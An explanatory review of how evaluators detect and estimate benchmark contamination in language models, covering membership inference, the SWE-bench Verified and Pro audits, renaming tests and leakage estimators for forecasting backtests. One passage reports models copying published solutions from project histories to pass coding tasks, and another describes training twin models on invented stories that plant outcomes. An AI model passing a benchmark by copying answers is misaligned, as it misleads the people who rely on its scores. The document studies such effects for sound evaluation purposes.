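| Test | What the evaluator needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
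|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the answer | The training data | The answer was there, though the model may not have retained it | No close copy was there, though a paraphrase may have been |
| Membership inference | Usually the model's probabilities for each word | Weak evidence that the model trained on the text | Very little |
| Ask the model for the answer | Its replies | The model can recall this answer | These prompts did not bring it out |
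| Alter the case | Its replies and a way to rebuild the case | The score depended on the altered details | The model did not need those details, but may have recognised others |
| Compare with unseen cases | Its replies and similar cases it cannot have seen | Something made the exposed cases easier | No large effect of memory, unless a difference in difficulty hid it |

### Searching the training data

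For a documented bug, an evaluator should search the training data for the fix, the advisory and any write-ups. Finding only the faulty code would not count as a leak. Developers can search their own models' training data, but outsiders can do so only when the data are public.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a search of this kind by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. They measured how closely each programming exercise in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks resembled text in the models' training data. Performance on the most similar and the least similar exercises differed by 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap is probably due to difficulty, because easy exercises have obvious solutions that many programmers have already written.

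### Why membership inference is close to guessing

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods rely on the fact that a model finds familiar text less surprising. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and its average surprise at a text of n words is called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word i, given the words before it).

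A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, or only that the text is simple. The strongest methods distinguish these cases by training many similar models, called reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of texts. About half of the reference models therefore train on any given text. The evaluator checks whether the tested model's loss on the text is closer to the losses of the reference models that trained on it or to the losses of those that did not.

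In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, an unusually large number, to test how well they could tell a model's training texts from other texts. The models they tested had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and had gone through their training data once, as is common in large training runs. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5.

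Even 0.70 is too low to separate individual seen cases from unseen ones. Suppose a benchmark has 60 cases that the model trained on and 40 that it did not, and the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags four of the 40 unseen cases will catch only about 18 of the 60 seen ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that most methods barely beat guessing at whether a text was in the training data. They give two reasons. First, the model goes through a huge training set only a few times, so a single text has little effect on it. Second, seen and unseen texts are hard to tell apart because a new text often shares long passages with older ones. Source code is an extreme example, since two successive versions of a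 file may differ by one line.

An experiment by Hayes and colleagues supports the first reason. They trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.62 on the first model and 0.74 on the second. It should therefore work better on a famous patch with hundreds of copies online than on an obscure commit.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they used the training cutoff to decide which texts the model had seen, so the unseen texts were all newer. A method could do well on such a test by recognising newer topics and vocabulary, without detecting any memory. Evaluators of retrospective benchmarks can easily make the same mistake, because they also sort their cases by date.

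Most of these methods also need the model's word probabilities, which commercial developers usually don't provide. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a text was in the training data using only the text the model generates. Their method performs as well as methods that use the probabilities, but those are weak themselves. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), most tests that use only a model's outputs combine a prompt that leads the model towards the text with an altered version of it. For example, an evaluator could show the model a real commit message among three rewritten ones and ask which is the original.

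Membership inference and recitation also measure different things. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a training text and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it. So a model may be able to recite a fix that membership inference does not flag.

### Asking for the fix: the audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known attempt to make models recite a benchmark's answers used SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix and has to write a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. In 2024 software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

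OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The first sign of trouble was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django problem whose hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that Django might have added a parameter of that name in version 4.1 or 4.2.

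OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's identifier, description, original fix and hidden tests, and over 15 turns it could adapt its prompts to earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information about the problem the reply added to what GPT-5 had supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

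All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier. It described the bug, a check on usernames that let through a trailing line break, and gave the corrected search pattern.
- GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the description, which said that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. That nearly gives away the fix. But the model also knew that the fix checked for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
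- Claude Opus 4.5 received a summary of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the affected lines and the comment above them. The fix had simply deleted those lines, so they were part of the public code before the fix. Quoting them shows that the model remembered Astropy's code, but an agent taking the test gets that code anyway.

These examples show that the models remember some problems, but not how much this raised their scores. Repeating the questioning on fixes published after the models' training data ended would be a useful control. Any "strong" ratings on those fixes would show how often GPT-5's hints and a good guess can be mistaken for memory.

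#### Faulty tests that reward memory

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the description did not specify.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention.
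- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. If every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

Such faults favor models that remember the answers. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem correctly but chooses another name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass. As scores approach the maximum, a larger share of the unsolved problems are likely to have such faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training.

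*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the same fault in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, a test depended on a name or file path the agent was not told and could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the overall ranking much the same, so a benchmark can reward remembered names and still rank the right model first.

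#### The suggested replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it had questioned models about that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder cases of remembered answers, and no model had recited a complete fix. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, SWE-bench Pro uses private code and projects with copyleft licences to limit how much of the benchmark models see in training. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which may discourage AI developers from training on the code but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

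OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the benchmark again. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The company estimated that about 30% were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

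*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. It also measured how much one model depended on copying. The model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved with access to GitHub. It still solved 237 of these, about two thirds, when GitHub was blocked, but the experiment can't show whether it did so by skill or from memory.

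The same uncertainty affects scores on the repaired benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks. The agents have no network access except to the model, but the fixes have long been public and may be in the model's training data. Ganhotra points out that the developers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mention signs of memorisation in footnotes to the coding scores in their launch announcements.

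An evaluator can also check submissions for signs that the model memorized the answer, as Endor Labs' reviewers did. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks such as writing tests, screens each submission by comparing it with the reference solution. This kind of screen misses reworded fixes, and a short match may mean only that the bug has one natural fix.

### Changing the names in the code

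Another approach is to change the details by which a model might recognise a case and see whether its score falls. *CheckerBench* used this method because it had too few recent tasks to test for memorisation by date. Only three of its 300 tasks had CVEs published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the fix for one of those had been public since the day before the release.

The test covered 100 tasks, each in three versions: the original, one with reworded instructions, and one with both the reworded instructions and new names for variables and functions. The new names had to make sense and be consistent throughout the code, the patch and the other files available to the agent. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of the new names.

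In a separate test without tools, the models received up to 16,000 characters of the faulty code. They had to name the CVE if they recognised it and otherwise answer "unknown".

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original | 43% | 55% |
| Success, reworded | 42% | 54% |
| Success, reworded and renamed | 39% | 52% |
| Named the exact CVE, reworded | 10% | 8% |
| Named the exact CVE, reworded and renamed | 1% | 1% |

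After renaming, Claude could rarely name the CVE, and its success rate barely changed. But renaming made this difference in only about nine tasks, so there was little room for a larger effect. If recognition had decided the outcome in a third of those tasks, success would have fallen by three points, which is the drop that *CheckerBench* reported. Recalling a CVE number is also a narrow measure of memory, since a model may remember a flaw and its repair without remembering the number.

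The result is also less certain because each model attempted each version of a task only once, so its scores could vary by chance. The researchers had decided in advance to call the effect small only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay within five points of zero. A three-point drop on 100 tasks can't meet that standard, because even the narrowest possible interval around it extends to about seven points.

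The result is also weak evidence about finding bugs. Every agent received the fix in its instructions, because the task was to write a program that detects that kind of flaw, so remembering the fix would have given it nothing new. When an agent has to find a flaw without being given the fix, remembering the fix could supply the whole answer. Evaluators of bug-finding benchmarks should therefore run their own renaming test, preferably several times per case.

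If the score falls, the model may have been relying on memory, or the new names may have made the code harder to understand. The name `check_length` describes what the function should do, and its replacement may be less informative. Renaming functions in code with newly found bugs as well would show how large that effect is.

### Open-source and closed-source code

An evaluator can use code that was never public instead of disguising old cases. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program with 1.7 million lines of code. Some of the researchers work for Teamscale's developer, which gave them access to code and bug reports that the models can't have trained on.

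For each vulnerability, the model received the files that the fix had changed and had to list the vulnerable methods (functions). A report counted as correct if it included at least one method that the developers had changed, and every other report counted as a false alarm. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. On the open-source code, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.76, for an F1 of 0.71.

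| Model | Training cutoff | Open source | Closed source | Open source, CVEs before 2023 | Open source, CVEs from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

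F1 was lower on the closed-source code for every model, by about 20 points on average. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%. The difference in F1 was statistically significant for both Claude models and o3-mini.

#### The split by date

To check the result, Dozono and colleagues divided the open-source vulnerabilities into 81 with CVEs from before 2023 and 19 with later ones. All five models scored lower on the later group, but the difference in F1 was significant only for o3-mini. They call this evidence inconclusive and suggest that splitting the data at the cutoff may not remove all contamination, since the vulnerable code may be older than its CVE.

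A simpler explanation is that the split did not separate seen from unseen cases. Only one of the 19 later CVEs was from 2024, and no model's training data ended before October 2023. Most of the later group could therefore have been in every model's training data, and nearly all of it in the data of the two Claude models. Scores fell most for the two OpenAI models, which had the earliest cutoffs, as we would expect if the models were remembering answers. But Gemini's cutoff was only a month later, and its score hardly fell. With only 19 cases, differences between models may also be due to chance.

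#### Whether the closed-source code was harder

Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, with unusually complex vulnerabilities or a difficult subject. The types of vulnerability give some reason to suspect this. The researchers sorted all the vulnerabilities into two broad classes, access control and injection, because the closed-source set had too few of each specific type.

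In the open-source set, every access control flaw was a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. Teamscale's access control flaws included other types. A missing permission check, for example, can be harder to spot because the reader has to know who should be allowed to do what. GPT-4o's F1 for access control flaws was 0.80 on open-source code and 0.45 on Teamscale. For injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands or code into the program's input, its F1 was slightly higher on Teamscale (0.67 against 0.63), but the Teamscale set had only ten such flaws.

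The 20-point drop therefore combines up to three effects: remembered answers, general familiarity with well-known projects, and a difference in difficulty. The drop is a useful warning for a company with private code whatever caused it, but it can't be used to estimate how much leakage raised the open-source scores.

Running a conventional scanner, which has no training data, on both sets would help test whether they differ in difficulty. If the scanner's score fell by a similar amount, difficulty would explain much of the drop. A better comparison would use many closed-source programs, matched with open-source ones by size, subject and type of flaw.

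Evaluators can also commission unseen tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) consists of 100 programming tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark and never published as fixes, and most of them remain private. This prevents models from learning the solutions from public code, but outsiders can't inspect the private ones. Evaluators also can't use its scores to measure how much memory raises scores on SWE-bench, because the two sets of tasks differ in more than whether models could have seen them.

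### Past questions and live forecasts

Forecasting offers a more direct check, because an evaluator can ask the same kind of question about the past and the future. If a backtest measures forecasting skill, its scores should be close to those on questions that nobody can answer yet. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, made this comparison for financial forecasts in China, the United States and Hong Kong. They used questions from three periods:

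- Training-era questions had forecast dates before June 2024, and their answers were public before the models' training cutoffs.
- Recent questions had forecast dates after July 2025, later than the cutoffs, but their answers were known by the time of the test.
- Live questions had no answers yet when the models made their forecasts.

A test for memory compares a model's scores on questions from the period its training data covers with its scores on more recent questions. In each of three markets, three models ranked companies by their future share returns, predicted how prices would react to events, and forecast figures that companies had not yet reported. The models scored higher on the training-era questions in 25 of 27 comparisons. Both exceptions were forecasts of price reactions in Hong Kong. The gaps were largest for forecasts of Chinese companies' reported figures, at 0.35 to 0.45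 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some outcomes, which is plausible, especially for published company figures. But easier market conditions in the earlier period could also explain some of the advantage. Human forecasts for both periods would help separate the two explanations, as they did in the study that told models to ignore what they knew.

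Recent questions avoid the problem of memory, but a model can still find their answers by searching. Liu and colleagues therefore compared recent questions with live ones in the US market under three search policies, using one-week periods. The table shows the average size of the gap between the two kinds of question across the three models and three tasks.

| Search policy | Average gap between recent and live scores |
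|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.120 |
| Only pages dated before the forecast, in old versions where available | 0.062 |
| The same, with a language model rejecting later or doubtful content | 0.029 |

The strictest policy had a smaller gap than ordinary search in all nine comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of price reactions, the gap fell from 0.23 to less than 0.01. This is good evidence that a backtest can come close to live performance if its questions are newer than the training data and the evaluator checks every page.

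The evidence covers only one market over very short periods, so a few large price movements could affect every score. Liu and colleagues describe such backtests as a practical proxy for live evaluation, not a substitute for it. They cite two earlier comparisons of past and live forecasting, by Wildman and colleagues (2025) and Chai and colleagues (2026), but say it remained unclear whether the agreement between the two holds across financial tasks.

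Close average scores don't guarantee the right ranking. In the main experiment, six models used the same research program, and four of the five differences between models next to each other in the ranking were smaller than 0.02. A remaining gap of 0.029 between the average scores is larger than those four differences, so the order could change if some models gained more from leaked pages than others.

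## Estimating how much leakage adds to a score

An evaluator who finds that a model remembers some answers still doesn't know how many points to take off its score. Membership inference can't be used to calculate that number, since it only estimates whether a text was in the training data. Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tries to estimate how much leakage inflates the score. Most of its experiments use forecasting questions, but its two estimators apply to any benchmark with dated cases.

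### How the before-and-after check goes wrong

The usual check for leakage compares scores from before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried the same kind of comparison where it should have found nothing. They took 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and gave each of five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the earlier half with the later half. To allow for difficulty, they scored each forecast against a crowd forecast recorded before the question resolved:

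score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)².

A positive score means the model beat the crowd. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have reported leakage in four of the five models, although none could have learned the outcomes in training if the published cutoffs are right.

The two researchers attribute the gaps to recency. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it also had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When they restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. So the size of the gap depended on the period and hardly at all on the model. Recency may not be the whole cause, though, because the gaps would have looked the same and shrunk in the same way if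 the crowd was easier to beat on the older questions. Either cause would make the check suggest leakage where there is none.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff can also miss exposure to the test material. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models on mathematics and physics questions that a language model had written from research papers. The models had trained on the older papers, yet across 26 months of questions their accuracy did not consistently fall after their cutoffs, and in several cases it rose slightly. Turning the papers into questions probably made it harder for the models to use what they had memorized.

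*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions, then again on a clean set of 94 newer questions, about half of which were among the original 208. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. The paper attributes these changes to contamination, but the newer questions' recency could explain some of them, and so could chance, since the second ranking used only 94 questions.

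### What scores alone leave open

For any group of questions,

observed error = honest error − leakage,

where the honest error is what the model would have made using only knowledge it was entitled to. After the cutoff, leakage is zero and the evaluator sees the honest error directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only the difference. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.16 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. At least three explanations fit.

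| Explanation | Honest error before cutoff | Leakage before cutoff | Observed error before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency alone | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Leakage alone | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Leakage, and harder questions before the cutoff | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Scoring more questions would measure the observed error of 0.16 more precisely but would not show which row is correct. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the inflation could be anything from zero to one minus the observed error, here 0.84. The upper end is implausible, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

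Equal errors on questions from before and after the training cutoff don't rule out leakage, because the older questions may have been harder. To measure leakage, the evaluator needs outside information about what the error would have been without it.

### How much a partial memory helps

A model may retain only a faint impression of an outcome. Zhang and Stadie represent this with a weight w between 0 and 1, which is how far memory moves the forecast from its honest value towards the outcome:

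actual forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks to (1 − w) times its honest size, so the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² times its honest size. The part that memory removes is

honest squared error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest squared error × w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens. The honest squared error is 0.7², or 0.49.

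| w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Even a weak memory of the outcome can distort a Brier score badly. Moving a forecast halfway to the truth gives three quarters of the benefit of perfect recall, because the score squares the error, and halving an error cuts its square to a quarter.

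The gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without leakage. If the model would have assigned a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, its squared error would have been 0.01, so even perfect recall could reduce the error by at most 0.01. Two backtests with the same share of exposed questions can therefore have very different inflation. By this formula, leakage inflates the score most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training data.

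The formula assumes that memory always moves the forecast towards the truth, which would be wrong for a model that half remembers a false rumour. The two estimators don't rely on this assumption, and measure the net effect of helpful and misleading memories.

Most bug benchmarks score only success or failure, so their scores involve no squaring. If p is the model's chance of solving a bug without leakage and w is its chance of reproducing a remembered solution, leakage raises the expected success rate by w(1 − p), as in the earlier example of 100 bugs. With p = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the success rate rises from 30% to 65%, half of the possible 70-point gain, so partial memory has no disproportionate effect.

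### A jump at the cutoff

One of the two estimators uses the cutoff date itself. Recency should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at that date therefore suggests leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In an invented example, a model has these average errors on questions from the three months on either side of its cutoff:

| Months from cutoff | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
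|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The error drifts up by 0.005 a month on each side. Extending the earlier trend forward to the cutoff gives 0.145, and extending the later trend back gives 0.195, so the jump is 0.05. The difference between the two averages is larger, at 0.07, because it includes the drift. In their main experiments, Zhang and Stadie compared averages within 90 days of the cutoff, or 160 days for code, without fitting trends, so some drift remains in their estimates.

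The method assumes that without leakage the error would not have jumped on that date, as it might if a forecasting site changed the kind of question it posts. It also needs a sharp cutoff, and real cutoffs are blurred. Text about an event keeps appearing for months, so training data contain little about outcomes from just before the cutoff. Some outcomes that resolve after the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, are practically certain before it, so the model can forecast them well without leakage. Both effects make the jump smaller, so a small jump does not rule out substantial leakage on older questions.

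A jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. Correcting a whole backtest requires extending the leak-free trend back over all the older cases. When the researchers tried this on coding problems for one version of GPT-4o, the implied correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and period they chose. They therefore report the jump rather than a corrected score.

In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, Hausman and Rapson (2017) warn economists about similar problems whenever the dividing line is a date. The method works best with many cases very close to the line, but on a timeline, getting more cases usually means going further from the line, where other things have changed too. They add that neighbouring periods resemble each other, which can bias the estimate if the analyst ignores it.

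### A clean comparison model

The other estimator compares the tested model with one that cannot have learned any of the answers. The change in the comparison model's error shows how much of the change in the tested model's error is not due to leakage. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

| | Error on older questions | Error on newer questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
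| Clean comparison model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the corrected error on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17.

The comparison model need not be as good as the tested one, but its honest error has to change by the same amount between the two periods as the tested model's. This is often not true of a weak, outdated model. If it has no useful information about either period and its error is 0.25 in both, the estimate rises to 0.06, because the whole change in the tested model's error counts as leakage, including any part due to its more recent knowledge. The estimate would be too low if the comparison model's honest error changed more than the tested model's, or if the comparison model had memorised some of the older answers itself.

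These requirements conflict. The comparison model needs an earlier cutoff than the tested model to be free of leakage on the older questions. But the same questions then lie further from its cutoff, where its knowledge may fade at a different rate. An evaluator can partly check for this by comparing the two models' trends on recent questions that cannot be in either model's training data.

Suitable models may not exist. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for them in results on 11 established benchmarks. In a set of 12 models, nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. A larger set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how the researchers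 weighted the items.

Families of models trained up to successive years are designed to allow a clean comparison. For each year's news headlines, *DatedGPT* compares the signal from a version trained only up to an earlier date with the signal from the family's latest version. In the PIT-4B family, the part of the signal that only the latest version provided was strongly associated with later share returns, with a premium of 40.1 basis points (0.401%). However, this measures leakage in the dated models, not in commercial ones.

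### Twin models with a planted leak

Nobody knows how much leakage inflates a commercial model's score, so Zhang and Stadie built two models for which they did know. They started from one version of Qwen3.5-35B and further trained two copies on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news stories about the forecasting questions. One copy's stories stated the outcomes, while the other's had the same topics, sources and lengths but omitted the outcomes, so that the second copy gained recent knowledge without the answers. They treated April 2026 as the cutoff.

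The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model did not already answer correctly with confidence. The researchers randomly assigned each question zero, one, four, 16 or 64 copies of its story. The inflation, which is the difference in error between the twins, was about zero for questions with no story, 0.01 for one copy, 0.04 for 16 and 0.063 for 64.

Because these twins received only a brief further round of training, the researchers also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted benchmark questions into the original training data. Inserting one copy raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

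#### Testing the partial-memory formula

To test the formula, the researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved towards the outcomes. The estimates ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 depending on the number of copies. They then sorted the questions into five groups by the clean twin's error and predicted the inflation in each. At 64 copies, the measured inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval for four of the five groups at 16 copies and three at 64. The prediction was least accurate in the hardest group, where it was too high.

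Sorting by error may exaggerate the pattern, because questions chosen for the clean twin's large errors will tend to show a large difference between the twins. The researchers avoided this problem by also sorting the questions into three groups by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. At 64 copies, the inflation in these groups was 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The lowest figure was for the most uncertain questions, where the formula predicted 0.127. At 16 copies, that group showed no inflation, though the formula predicted 0.125. The algebra is correct for any single question, but w evidently falls as questions get harder, so an evaluator who applied one average w to every question could overcorrect badly.

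#### Why the jump was twice the true inflation

The researchers next measured the leak as an outside auditor would, by comparing scores before and after the pretended cutoff.

| | Twin with outcomes | Twin without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain before-and-after gap | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The jump revealed the leak, and a false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no jump. But the jump was more than twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 over the 988 questions. About 0.025 of the jump came from memorised outcomes, 0.012 also appeared in the clean twin, and 0.015 came from a side effect of the planted stories. None of these three parts was statistically significant by itself.

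The side effect arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". Training on them biased the leaky twin toward "no", lowering its probabilities of "yes" by about nine or ten percentage points, even on questions without a story. This had almost no effect on its scores for the older questions, fewer than a fifth of which resolved "yes", but it worsened its scores for the newer ones, more than a third of which did. The size of a jump at the cutoff doesn't show how much of it comes from better scores before the cutoff and how much from worse scores after. The researchers therefore read a jump as the total effect of contamination at the boundary, which may be larger or smaller than the inflation of the backtest.

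The experiment shows that the jump can detect a known leak, and that its size is a poor guide to how many points to subtract. It does not show that the jump is better than the plain check. The plain gap separated the twins just as well in this case, because the clean twin's recent knowledge produced almost no gap.

### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then combined the two methods on four commercial or openly released models. They measured the jump in each model's lead over two comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both have January 2026 cutoffs, so neither should show a jump of its own at the dates tested.

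| Model | Cutoff | Jump | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 |

None of the jumps was significant. However, the comparison models may have memorised the same older outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores removes part of the leakage effect from the estimate.

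A separate test used GPT-5, whose training data end in September 2024, as a clean comparison for five models on questions from 2025 and 2026. Qwen3.5's plain gap of 0.060 had suggested leakage, but the comparison reduced it to 0.020, which was not significant. No model had a significant positive result, and two had significant negative ones, perhaps because GPT-5's performance changed more over the period than theirs did. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 to 0.055, as expected with a weak comparison model. The test divided the questions at July 2025 for every model, but Qwen's developer gives the training cutoff only as 2026, so answers from both before and after the dividing date could have leaked. The test would not have detected leakage of equal size in both periods.

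#### The jump for GPT-5.5

The exception came from a cleaner comparison, with forecasts that models submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes existed and that therefore can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's lead over the archived forecasts of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 dropped by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). With other time windows, the drop ranged from 0.061 to 0.087.

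This is evidence of leakage, which the researchers call a "contamination footprint, not an accusation", but it rests on 60 questions from before the cutoff. They calculated their interval by resampling groups of questions from the same site and month. The 60 questions came from at most four forecasting sites over three months, so they form at most 12 groups, and intervals based on so few groups tend to be too narrow. Jumps of up to 0.048, some of them significant, also appeared at dates with no cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier gave a jump of −0.017, when a single December cutoff should have given 0.042, though only 18 questions came from before the earlier date.

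#### Two older models on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, each dated by its contest. The researchers compared each model's success rates on problems from the 160 days before and after its cutoff, then subtracted the change in models with 2025 cutoffs. The jump was 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff, and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. GPT-4o's jump remained when the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, but Claude's became marginal.

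The researchers repeated the test on four newer models and found no clear leak. GPT-5's result was a significant −11.9 points, which leakage cannot explain. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption that the models' scores would change equally without leakage had failed. That error was larger than either of the jumps they attribute to leakage, so their case depends on the checks at other dates.

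### What a null result can exclude

A result that is not significant means little until the evaluator knows what the test could have detected. Zhang and Stadie give each null result a power floor:

power floor = 2.8 × standard error.

If the true effect is as large as the floor, the test will detect it about 80% of the time. The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detecting the effect.

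The floors were 0.053 to 0.111 for the four models in the table and 0.046 to 0.098 for the five compared with GPT-5. The leak planted in the twins had a true average inflation of 0.024, below every floor. Commercial models could therefore have leaks of that size that these tests would usually miss.

The upper end of the confidence interval shows how large a difference in leakage the data can rule out. For Kimi K2.6 in the GPT-5 comparison, the interval ran from −0.058 to 0.010, so leakage is unlikely to have differed by more than 0.010 between the two periods if GPT-5 was a fair comparison. For Qwen3.5, the upper end was 0.074, so a serious leakage problem could have gone undetected.

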